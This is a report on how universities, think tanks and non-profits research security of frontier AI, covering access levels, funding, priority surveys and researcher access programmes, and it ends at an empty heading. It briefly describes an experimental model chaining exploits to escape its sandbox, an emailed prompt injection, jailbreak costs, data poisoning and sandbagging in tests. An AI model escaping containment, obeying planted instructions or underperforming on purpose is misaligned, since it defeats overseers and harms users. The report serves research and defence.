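# Security research on advanced AI by universities, think tanks and non-profits

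## What this research covers and who does it

Security research on advanced AI covers how people can attack, steal or misuse AI systems, what those systems can do in attacks on others, and how to prevent the damage. It focuses on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The companies that train and release these models, known as developers, do much of the research themselves. Government agencies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also do some. The rest comes from university laboratories, think tanks and non-profits that neither build frontier models nor belong to a government. These outside groups usually have less access to a model than its developer does, and they cannot compel anyone to give them more.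 But they have no model of their own to protect, and they can publicly compare rival companies' models.

### From image classifiers to language models

The field grew out of academic work on adversarial examples in the 2010s. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model err. For instance, the pixel values in a photograph of a dog can be changed so slightly that a person still sees a dog but the model reports some other animal. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from RAND, the security firm Irregular and others, points out that this early work assumed narrow models. Each model did one job, such as recognising images or detecting fraud, within a larger system, so a successful attack did limited damage.

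General-purpose language models upset that assumption, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and faster from 2023. A firm may now use the same model for customer service, software development and decision support, so one compromise can spread to all three. The change also reduced researchers' access to the systems they study, which causes much of the difficulty in outside research today. A university laboratory could train an image classifier, inspect its internals and attack it on its own computers, but hardly any can afford to train a frontier language model, and the strongest ones mostly sit on company servers.

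### Three things called AI security

As the models changed, the phrase "AI security" stretched to cover three different activities.

The oldest strand of this research is protecting AI systems from attack and theft. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) uses "AI security" only in this sense, defining it as a system's resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. The definition borrows the three classic aims of computer security: confidentiality (nobody steals the model), integrity (nobody tampers with it) and availability (it keeps running). In their talk *The AI Security Landscape*, Lahav, a founder of Irregular, and Nevo, a RAND researcher, say this protection matters mainly because anyone who gets hold of a model can remove many of its safety measures fairly easily. On their account, a developer could solve every problem of safe behaviour and still lose the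 benefit in one break-in.

Other researchers study AI as a tool, measuring how much it helps people carry out cyberattacks or defend against them. In a typical test, they give a model software with a hidden flaw and record whether it can find and exploit the flaw. Both attackers and defenders can use this skill. *After Mythos*, by Rosen and Covino, recounts how Anthropic judged the cyber abilities of its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for public release and gave limited access to defenders so that they could repair their systems before attackers caught up.

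The newest activity is protecting other systems from AI agents that act against them, even when no human attacker is involved. An agent is a model that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI mentions a developer whose experimental model chained several exploits to escape its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. This research covers permissions, monitoring and containment. Mackoul (2026), in *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence*, lists some of the questions it raises that ordinary software rarely did, including how to give an agent login credentials and how to stop a compromised agent from corrupting the decisions of other agents that rely on it.

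Gekker and colleagues count all of this as AI security, along with technical standards. They mostly leave aside a still wider usage, in which the term covers AI's whole role in national strategy. The narrow definition is clear, but it leaves out agents that do harm unprompted, which now seems too large an omission. The broad definition could mislead readers, because a good result in one activity is little evidence of good results in the others. A company can guard its model files well and still sell a model that any patient user can persuade to help with a cyberattack.

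### The basic vocabulary

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, stored in a very large file. Anyone who copies the file can run the model on their own machines and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Gekker and colleagues estimate the research investment behind frontier weights at billions of dollars.

Most customers use a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the model and receive answers, and never handle the weights. A travel company's chatbot might pass each customer's question to OpenAI's API and display the reply, while the weights stay with OpenAI. A closed model is available only through its developer's service. An open-weight model, such as those in Meta's Llama family, can be downloaded, inspected and altered by anybody, and its developer cannot recall the copies. Keeping a model closed does not fully prevent copying,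 because someone can collect its answers through the API and train a second model to imitate them, a method called distillation. Lahav and Nevo cite OpenAI's claim that the Chinese company DeepSeek used distillation to help build its best-known model.

Researchers sort access to a model into three levels, which *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out. The paper was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. A tester might, for example, use access to a model to find out whether it will help write malicious software.

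- With black-box access, the tester sees only outputs. She can ask a thousand times in a thousand ways and count the refusals.
- With grey-box access, she sees some of the internals, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. She may find that a refusal won by a hair.
- With white-box access, she has the weights, the architecture, the training data and the developer's documentation. She can look for the internal activity that produces refusals, switch it off, and find out what the model is able to do without it.

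Each step up makes the test more rigorous and gives the developer more to lose if the tester is careless or someone hacks her.

A threat model states who the attacker is, what they want, and what they can see and do. For an earlier report on protecting weights, RAND and Irregular (then called Pattern Labs) listed 38 ways of attacking an AI company and assessed which attackers could manage each. Nearly anyone can leave infected USB sticks in the company's car park for an employee to plug in. Other methods are for states, including Tempest, which uses the electromagnetic signals that electronic equipment gives off to work out what a machine is processing. Tempest is an example of a side channel, meaning information that leaks through physical effects such as timing, power use or radiation instead of through the intended output. The researcher Wim van Eck published the technique in 1985, when,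 according to Lahav and Nevo, governments had already been using it for about four decades. They infer that states probably have methods today that nobody outside knows of. That is plausible, but no outside group can check it, and including unknown methods in a threat model does little to help a defender decide what protections to build.

Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. It often targets the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, and an input that gets past them is called a jailbreak. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four frontier models for its leaderboard, automatically recombining known tricks. It looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking. The testers found universal jailbreaks in every field for Grok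 4.5, from Elon Musk's xAI, with $58 worth of attempts. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimate that finding one would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume an attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit, and someone with expertise could probably do better.

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection the user is usually the victim. Someone plants instructions in material that the model will read, and the model follows them as though they came from the user. For example, a woman might ask her AI assistant to summarise her inbox, and the assistant might obey an instruction in one message to forward all the others to a stranger. Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. An attacker might post thousands of sample programs online, all with the same subtle flaw, in the hope that a future model will train on them and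 write the flaw into its users' software.

### Universities, think tanks and evaluators

University laboratories mostly produce papers that explain a method in enough detail for others to repeat or dispute it. For example, Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his co-authors argued at an academic conference in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. As Hurel and colleagues summarise the argument, a tester who sees only inputs and outputs can easily mistake what caused what. At the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager investigated which kinds of access researchers need. Mackoul's article reports that two bodies representing American computing researchers also advised CAISI, at its request, on the security of AI agents. They urged the government to give companies reasons to design security in from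 the start, and called for closer ties between academic researchers and security practitioners in industry.

Think tanks write for officials, and their typical product is a report or memo that ends in recommendations. RAND is the largest of those working on AI security, and its Center on AI, Security, and Technology covers subjects ranging from securing frontier models to the biological risks of AI. RUSI's access study drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a smaller American organisation that works on AI policy related to national security. *After Mythos*, which Rosen and Covino wrote for IAPS, is a good example of a think tank memo. It addresses the White House, names the agency that should carry out each step, and proposes a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI. Such documents seldom contain experiments. Their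 value depends on whether their writers have understood the technical evidence and how government works, and a reader can check their grasp of the evidence more easily.

Non-profit evaluators test models and publish measurements. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. It published the Frontier Risk Report, a pilot assessment of the danger from agents that AI companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to METR's *Why donate?*. Leaderboards are the other common type of product. FAR.AI has one, which anyone can read without the companies' cooperation.

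### Where the edges blur

Few of these organisations are entirely independent of governments and developers. RAND is the clearest example of reliance on government. Its revenue in the 2025 fiscal year was $469.7 million, and the federal entries in its *How We're Funded* add up to about $334 million, or 71%. Its federal clients include the National Security Agency. Private companies provided less than 1% of its revenue. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* show that federal agencies supplied 92% of its revenue from American contracts and grants, which excludes gifts and foreign work. RAND also runs four research centres that exist to assist the government, three for the Department of War and one for Homeland Security.

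RAND's overall accounts do not show who paid for a particular study. Donors support much of the AI centre's research, which RAND says its own staff often initiate. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, gave $6 million that RAND's president assigned to the centre's predecessor. An institution that depends on federal contracts may still hesitate to embarrass its main client, but the accounts cannot show whether RAND has done so.

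Other think tanks have different mixes of funding. The Center for a New American Security in Washington lists Amazon, the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman and a Defense Department office among its largest donors for the year to September 2025. IAPS says it accepts no money from for-profit organisations. Google, which has an obvious stake in the subject, supported RUSI's study of how developers should open their models to outside testers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is part of Georgetown University, so it is both a think tank and a university centre. CSET's *Funding Policy* states that questions from policymakers help to set its research agenda.

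For evaluators, the problem comes from their ties to developers. METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It has support from AISI and a contract with the European AI Office. But it also uses large amounts of free model access from AI companies, so a developer unhappy with METR could withdraw that access, though it couldn't threaten METR's salaries. FAR.AI publishes rankings meant to press developers to improve, and it also offers them pre-release testing and consulting, according to *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*. The two roles can support each other, since a consultant learns things an outsider would miss, but working for developers also gives FAR.AI a reason to stay on good terms with companies it ranks.

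Irregular is strictly a contractor, not a university, think tank or non-profit, but it contributes to their research. It has $80 million in funding, led by the venture capital firms Sequoia and Redpoint, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired it to stress-test their models. According to the company's *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, OpenAI cites Irregular's evaluations in the system cards, or technical summaries, for several models. Irregular wrote the report on protecting weights with RAND, and *AI Security Priorities* lists its staff among the lead authors. That paper's other co-authors include Lisa Einstein of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, and an employee of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Academic and commercial researchers often write papers together, partly because companies have the models and the data.

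According to the agenda's disclosure statement, Irregular could profit if governments and companies adopt several of the recommendations, including common specifications for high-end red teaming, which ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Outside experts supplied the scores for that ranking, but Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. RAND gave its peer reviewers the full disclosure and asked them to check whether the method favoured anyone with a financial interest.

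## Choosing a question that an outside group can answer

An outside group can spend a year on an important question and fail because the evidence is on a company's servers or in classified files. It can also spend the year rediscovering something a developer already knows. To avoid both, it has to find out what developers and state agencies study, what only they can see, and how much of this they publish.

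### What companies and universities publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used an OpenAI model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them by topic. Universities accounted for 795 of these and companies for 383.

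The companies' research increasingly concentrates on the period before a model's release, when they train it to behave as intended and test whether it does. Research on ethics and bias now comes only from universities. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers study what happens once customers are using a model, including persuasion, misinformation, coding errors, and medical or financial use.

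Strauss and colleagues suspect a commercial motive, since a company gains little by publicising harm from a product it sells. That may be part of the reason, but universities have no such product and do barely better, so a lack of data probably matters too. Only developers hold the logs of what users ask, the reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust each model and the internal test results. Anthropic, for instance, has reported that people used its Claude models for recruitment fraud, writing malware and running political bot networks. An outsider could hardly have compiled that report. Even what Anthropic publishes is incomplete, because its tool for studying conversations without exposing users' identities covers people who use the Claude app but not business customers who reach the model through the API.

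Company papers also get more attention. Across all their generative AI research, the companies averaged about 78 citations a paper and the universities 22, after the researchers divided the credit for joint papers. A university laboratory that picks a subject Google DeepMind already publishes on should expect fewer readers, even if its work is good.

The count is only a rough guide to security research. It covers safety and reliability, a much wider category, and the researchers left out system cards, where companies report many of their own tests of misuse and attack. Their data also stop in March 2025, when far fewer companies were using AI agents.

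### What state agencies study

A state agency can combine access to unreleased models with secret knowledge of real attackers. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before their release and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the Home Office, the police and the intelligence community. According to its *Our Research Agenda*, the institute favours work on risks that could cause widespread harm or threaten national security, and on solutions that a government body is best placed to deliver. Its subjects include cyberattacks, crime, dangerous science, AI systems that escape control, and manipulation of people. It has built more than 80 automated tests for cyberattacks alone, and specialists also question models by hand to find the upper limit of the models' abilities.

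The agenda leaves out the institute's work on dangerous science and states that the institute cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives. An outside group therefore can't always tell whether the institute has already answered the group's question. Some duplication is unavoidable, but it does some good because a university can publish its method for others to check.

The U.S. Department of Commerce rewrote the mandate of CAISI, the American centre, in June 2025. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) tells CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. CAISI must also compare American and foreign systems, and represent American interests against what the department considers burdensome foreign regulation. The statement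 mentions backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, only in adversaries' systems. A university could run the same tests on American open-weight models and would not need government approval to make the comparison.

### What outside researchers say they want to know

No ministry sets the agenda for outside researchers, so they often draw one up at meetings, usually with companies and officials present. In April 2026 the US National Academies held a two-day meeting on research priorities for securing AI, at the request of the National Science Foundation, which funds university research. The programme, National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026), had sessions on threat models, adapting ordinary computer security, agents and measurement, and set aside nearly two hours to define "AI security". University researchers sat on most of the panels, but none of the four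 panellists on agents came from a university. D'Amico (2026), in *Securing AI Systems*, reports that an issue paper on priorities and gaps will follow. That paper may well influence which proposals win grants, since the official responsible for the foundation's AI funding strategy opened the meeting.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. It groups research into risk assessment, building trustworthy systems, control, and societal resilience. The contributors added societal resilience in 2026 because rising misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough. The document doesn't rank these priorities, and probably couldn't have with so many rivals contributing.

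It also doesn't say who should do the work. Its list on cyber misuse mixes tasks for different kinds of institutions. Anyone with enough computing power can, as a test, retrain an open-weight model to do harm and measure what it can then do. Watching large numbers of deployed agents for signs of a coordinated attack requires a developer's or cloud company's data. A scheme for reporting serious incidents depends more on lawyers and officials than on experiments.

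The document also contains a good argument for university work on open-weight models. Casper and Mindermann estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability measured. A laboratory that cannot examine a closed model's internals can therefore study an open model that is nearly as capable, and other laboratories can repeat the work.

### Rating questions by importance and tractability

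Agendas of this kind give funders dozens of worthy topics without ranking them. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to provide a ranking in *Expert Survey*, a study for the think tank IAPS. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew. Fifty-three did so between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of those who described their backgrounds were academics, and only one worked mainly for a government.

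The experts rated their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first, on importance, was that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

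Four experts rated access control and interface hardening, which includes building narrow gateways to a model's weights so that no employee can copy them alone. Their average ratings were 4.75 out of 5 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Multiplying the two gives a promise score of 13.06, which ranked the area 44th. Tests of models' hacking ability scored 4.50 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, ranking fifth with a promise score of 19.13. Forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow ranked first with 21.25, though only three people rated its importance.

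The ranking is fragile because so few experts rated each area. The survey collected 546 assessments, or about five per area, and the researchers dropped 29 areas with fewer than three ratings. If one of the four experts who rated access control had scored its tractability two points higher, the average would have been 3.25 and the promise score 15.44, moving the area from 44th to 26th. O'Brien and colleagues call the results directional.

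The scale can also confuse confidence with the size of a benefit. Someone who strongly agrees that an area matters may be very confident of a modest benefit, and multiplying the ratings treats that confidence as a larger benefit. The experts were rating their own fields too, so it is not very surprising that 52 of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable.

The most useful result for a group choosing a project may be the list of areas that scored well on importance and poorly on tractability. The survey's summary counts eight "highly important but not tractable" areas, and these are the eight with a gap of at least one point:

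| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) |
|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) |
| Supply-chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) |
| How language models reason internally | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) |
| Preventing a model from copying out its own weights | 4.00 (4) | 2.75 (4) |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 (4) | 3.25 (4) |
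| Confidential computing | 4.57 (7) | 3.43 (7) |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 (4) | 3.00 (4) |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) |

Confidential computing means running a model inside a sealed part of the hardware, where even the machine's owner cannot read the weights. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to output what it internally represents as true. That area and the study of internal reasoning are about understanding models, while the other six areas are security engineering.

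A score of 3 is neutral, and only two of the eight averages fall below it, so "not tractable" is too strong. Internal reasoning, at 3.50, is even on the survey's separate list of the 15 most promising areas. The experts seem to doubt that $10 million and two years would be enough. This is easy to understand for the engineering areas, because $10 million pays for a good prototype, but chip makers, data centres and developers all have to change their equipment or habits before it protects anybody's weights. Kraprayoon (2025), who also co-wrote the survey, adds in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* that companies may fail to coordinate on defences against hostile states when no customer is clearly asking for them. The survey proposes larger and longer programmes, mostly with government money.

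A university can still work in these areas if it takes on a small enough problem, but it should not promise to secure a data centre. It might use models it trains itself to test ways of detecting poisoned data, or prove mathematically that a scheme for handling encryption keys works as intended.

### Rating questions by cost-effectiveness

*AI Security Priorities*, the 2026 agenda from RAND, Irregular and others, covers government policy as well as technical research. Gekker and colleagues began with five interviews, having invited 30 people, and drew up a list of about 60 possible projects. Fourteen people at a workshop added to the list and rated each project's importance. Seven other experts estimated the effort each would take, and two researchers searched public sources for work already under way. The team then calculated:

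cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The extra 1 stands for the new project. The formula assumes that everybody working towards a goal contributes equally, so a newcomer to a field with four existing efforts gets a fifth of the credit. The team took roughly the ten best projects on importance and the ten best on cost-effectiveness, then merged some that overlapped, which left 18 priority areas.

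The two rankings look very different:

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Specifications for top-tier red teaming | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| Public hub of security guidance and tools | 8.75 | 2.29 |

The public hub ranked first for cost-effectiveness, with less than a fifth of the deterrence strategy's importance, because it is easy to build and few people are building one. Judging by the published scores, the team divided the hub's importance by about 4 and that of confidential computing by about 2,000. A small non-profit might sensibly follow the cost-effectiveness ranking, but a government that did so would get a good public hub and leave model weights badly protected.

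The importance scores are also less precise than their decimals suggest. Participants used a five-point scale, which the team converted to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a project's average depends almost entirely on how many people gave it the top mark. If one of the 14 participants had raised a project from a 4 to a 5, its average would have gone up by at least 6.4 points, more than the 5.9 points between first and fifth place. The search for existing work covered only what was public, so a topic that looks neglected may have a large team working on it inside Google.

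Commercial interests are more relevant to some of the results than others. Irregular has a stake in the recommendations on auditing, which it sells, as well as those on red teaming. Auditing protocols were the only project in both top tens on the raw scores. Two authors co-founded Irregular and hold equity in it. Another, Everett Smith, did his part of the work at RAND and co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up whose products monitor AI agents. According to the disclosure statement, the paper's recommendations on governing agents could expand that company's market. Half the workshop participants also came from industry. None of this shows that anyone skewed a score, but readers have more reason to want a second opinion on the auditing and agent recommendations than on the deterrence strategy, from which neither company has an obvious way to profit.

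Confidential computing scored well on importance and badly on practicality in both exercises. The agreement gives these ratings some support, but the IAPS respondents were anonymous, so outsiders can't check whether some of the same people took part in both. Neither exercise scored projects on whether an outsider could get the evidence, so a group has to work that out for itself.

### Money

Government contracts support much of the work at RAND, but smaller non-profits depend heavily on a few philanthropic donors. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given $25 million in grants for testing agents on realistic tasks, according to O'Brien and colleagues. It also planned to spend $40 million through a call for proposals that closed in April 2025 and covered 21 research topics, including whether models can hide dangerous behaviour from testers. Redwood Research, a non-profit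 that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they work against their users, has received money from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute.

Donors' interests affect which questions get asked. The Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported Strauss and colleagues, who asked about everyday commercial harm. A group whose question doesn't fit one donor's view of AI risk may need to try other donors before changing the question.

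Kraprayoon wants the American government to pay for more of the research that companies neglect. He proposes a consortium in which developers would contribute model access and computing credits in exchange for early use of the results. He also proposes a fellowship for doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and the managers of small, fast awards. The fellowship would cost about $40 million a year, including its grants. He estimates a pilot could start with $5 million to $10 million.

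### People

The supply of researchers may limit this work more than money does. Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving estimates that about 120 people have made significant contributions to securing AI infrastructure against the gravest risks. Many work on it only part-time, so she puts the total at 40 to 60 full-time equivalents.

Chaver made the estimate by listing organisations and guessing how many people at each worked on relevant projects. She calls the investigation relatively shallow and says she probably missed independent and unpublished work. The estimate covers five problems: protecting models from theft and tampering, controlling who may use them, verifying what large computing centres are doing, using untrusted AI workers safely, and stopping AI systems that run without permission. Her estimate for the last problem is between one and five people.

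The estimate leaves out red teaming and tests of hacking ability, which she considers comparatively well staffed, and anything that depends mainly on machine-learning research. It includes companies, so it doesn't count only outside researchers. Her employer funds this field and the post encourages people to join it, so she had some reason to stress how few people work in it. Even if the true number were three times as high, it would be small for the amount of work to be done.

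Chaver also describes a division of labour that helps in choosing questions. A policy organisation defines a problem and proposes a solution, a technical organisation turns the proposal into something usable, and industry or regulators adopt it. She says IAPS was the first to publicly promote verifying the location of advanced chips. The idea later appeared in the Trump administration's AI plan, and Nvidia developed it as a feature. This doesn't prove that IAPS caused the result, but it shows the kind of question a think tank can usefully raise without a laboratory. Chaver finds the technical stage the weakest, with many proposals that no technical organisation outside the big developers has picked up.

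Meanwhile, AI companies are hiring the people who might do that work. The Information reported that several well-known professors left for AI companies in 2026, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. Bo Li, who sat on the National Academies' panel on threat models in April, went to Meta in July, as did Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford computer scientist. Joey Gonzalez, a Berkeley professor, expects most of his colleagues who are on leave at AI companies to stay there.

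Companies attract university researchers with computing power as much as with salaries, but the salaries have become hard to refuse. *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 爱范儿, cites a working paper that followed about 42,000 AI researchers in the United States. Annual pay for the top 1% rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in companies and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities. Researchers under 40 were about six times as likely as older researchers to leave a university, and about 70% of those who moved to a company were still in one five years later.

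Some academics work for AI companies without giving up their university posts. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*, a reprint of a Washington Post article, describes several who did so while on leave. The companies get new ideas from people who still have some of an outside expert's authority, but they have not always let these employees publish their findings. In Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), some professors saw no change in the number of shared posts, while a New York University academic thought competition for talent had reduced it.

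Researchers who stay outside the AI companies also lack access to the newest systems. Two academics point out in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier 2026) that company researchers use models months ahead of anything the public can get. OpenAI reports that its median researcher's AI agents do 3.1 days' worth of work for each day of human labour. Universities are therefore at their greatest disadvantage on questions that need many experiments done quickly.

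Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* advises universities to build a broad community in which junior researchers can do well, rather than try to match company pay. This suggests that a laboratory should choose a project that a student can finish if the professor leaves, and document the code and data along the way, because a five-year plan that depends on one famous researcher is a risky use of a grant.

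### A worked choice

Suppose a university laboratory has two doctoral students, a modest computing budget and two years. A think tank has three analysts, good contacts in government and nine months. They are considering three questions.

The university is well placed to test how much help with cyberattacks an open-weight model will give after someone retrains it for harm. The students can download the weights, retrain several models in a controlled setting and compare each with its original on the same tests. They don't need a company's permission, and no company can end the study by closing an account. The Singapore document lists this kind of stress test among its priorities. A developer that has just released the model has little reason to publicise a bad result, and a state agency might keep one secret.

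The main danger is that newer models may have replaced the ones under study before the paper appears. Testing several generations of models would help, since a trend stays useful for longer than a single score. The laboratory would also have to publish its measurements without releasing the retrained models. The think tank would need to hire staff before it could begin.

*What should an AI company have to report after a break-in or serious misuse, to whom, and how soon?* The think tank should take this question. Its analysts can study reporting rules in other industries, interview security staff who won't speak on the record, and draft wording an official could use. Protocols for reporting incidents scored 32.50 for importance in *AI Security Priorities* and came seventh for cost-effectiveness, which gives the choice some independent support. A law professor could answer it equally well,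 but a journal article might appear after the vote on the bill.

The analysts would not know how often such incidents happen, which affects how much a reporting rule would cost. They could calculate the cost at several possible incident rates. Without that calculation, companies could fairly object that the proposal might create too much paperwork.

Outside groups cannot find out what share of attempts to use a company's AI agents for cyberattacks its monitoring catches. A government deciding whether to trust that monitoring would want to know, but the calculation needs the number of attempts that the monitoring missed. Outsiders see only the cases that the company announces or that victims trace back to it. The developer itself would have to take a random sample of old sessions, have experts read them and estimate how many attacks the monitoring missed. A state agency could add cases from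 police files if the developer gave it the logs to match them with.

Each group could answer a smaller question. The university could stage attacks in a test environment and measure how many a publicly available monitor detects. That would give a detection rate for the students' attacks, but real criminals may behave quite differently. The think tank could work out which monitoring figures developers ought to disclose and who should check them. If a developer offered the laboratory its logs, the laboratory could study the original question, but it would first need an agreement that let it publish the answer even if it embarrassed the developer.

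## Getting access to models and internal data

Anyone with a credit card can start testing a developer's public model, but a laboratory that needs the developer's logs must wait for an invitation. Other routes lie between these two, and each shows a researcher something different. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that people often group together as "access": how far a tester can see into the model, what the developer tells her about it, and how long she has. A group can have plenty of one and very little of another. For example, a student who downloads an open-weight model can study every weight for years and still not know what data the developer trained it on.

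### Paying for the API

An ordinary API account gives black-box access to the product that other customers use. The researcher pays for each request and accepts the terms of service. This access is well suited to studying what the public can already get a model to do. It is much less useful for finding out what the model could do without its safeguards because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, the safeguards can hide its real abilities. Limits on the number of requests may also keep the sample too small for reliable statistics. Since access begins only when the product goes on sale, researchers cannot use it to warn anyone of problems before release.

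*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, found that thorough testing could be too expensive for some researchers and that most developers did not make it clear enough when a model had changed. A researcher who tests a chatbot in March and again in June may be comparing two different models, or the same model behind a new filter. She should at least record the exact version and date of every test and keep all the answers. The developer may also suspend her account if it mistakes her red teaming for real misuse, in addition to any legal risk she faces.

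One study found that in 2024 the developers it examined shared neither their training data nor information about how people used their models. Anthropic has since published some research on usage, but an API account still doesn't give researchers access to either kind of data.

### Free credits and seats

Several programmes lower researchers' costs without giving them deeper access to the model. They provide credits, which pay for API requests or cloud computing, or seats, which are accounts in a product such as ChatGPT. Lavinda's *After the Award* (2026) reports that Anthropic has announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientific research groups. Half the programmes in her study accept only certain types of institution.

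Developers choose who benefits from their own access programmes. Harrington and Vermeulen worried that this lets developers favour research that fits their priorities or threatens their business less. A group planning a study that might embarrass a developer would probably do better to pay for access.

Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, wanted to know what happens after a researcher gets access. On 19 September 2026 she saved the public terms of 15 programmes. She kept the ten that were open or recurring, served academic or non-profit researchers, and explicitly offered AI models or computing for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic ran six of these, a US government agency ran one, and universities or a consortium ran the other three. Each programme's terms were then classified on ten points in two separate passes, both with help from AI models.

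She had expected many hidden requirements but found only three across the ten programmes. Most explained clearly who could apply but were vague about what came next. Six did not state how long access would last, and seven reported no measure of use or results. In eight or nine, the terms did not establish that a researcher could begin their intended work after the award without their institution's approval. That last figure is uncertain because it includes unclear cases and the two passes agreed on only five of the ten programmes.

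Lavinda also followed one award of her own, a 25-seat workspace for a scientific team at an American university. Under university policy, staff were to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. She asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public data and what approval that would need. The system issued a ticket, but she had no substantive answer after 18 days, and the university had still not replied when she published.

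This single-author study relies on AI-assisted coding. Its one case is the author's own, and one case cannot show how common such delays are. Eighteen days is not very long for a university to review an outside product, but a security laboratory would probably face harder questions than a chemist working with public data, because it would want to send the model malicious requests. Where the terms in Lavinda's sample stated a duration, it was usually a year, and waiting on an unanswered ticket can take up much of that time. A laboratory should therefore get its university's approval before applying for the seats.

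### Vetted programmes

Some developers give approved users a version of a model that refuses fewer requests. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, which Hurel and colleagues describe as a vetting system that lets cybersecurity researchers use more permissive models for defensive work. If the ordinary model refuses to analyse a malicious program, a researcher cannot tell whether it could have done so. A more permissive version removes much of that doubt, although the researcher still sees only the model's outputs.

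The programme covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't help researchers studying whether a model can manipulate voters. Anthropic has a scheme for verifying life-science organisations. Verification lasts a year in standard cases and about six months for high-risk uses, according to Lavinda's data. Developers can end such access early, and government limits complicated access further in 2026.

### Open weights and public computers

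Researchers can study and change the internals of an open-weight model, subject to the licence, and keep the same version for as long as they like. Charnock and colleagues report that white-box methods have proved most useful on open models for uncovering harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. They wrote that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluators had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

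Researchers cannot learn from a model's weights how a company filters and monitors the model in its own service, or what customers ask it. They may find a weakness in the model alone that the company's filters would have caught, or miss one that appears only when the model has access to email and a web browser.

An open-weight model may be free to download, but running a large one takes expensive hardware. American researchers can apply to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, a National Science Foundation scheme that allocates computing power to research projects. A group studying an open-weight model supplies the model and the experiment. The agency, not the company that made the model, decides who gets computing time. NAIRR is one of the six programmes in Lavinda's study whose public terms gave no duration, and she found no statement of who is liable for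 how researchers use it. A British scheme, the AIRR Hartree Centre Cloud Pilot, had already closed to applications when she collected her documents.

### How much access is enough?

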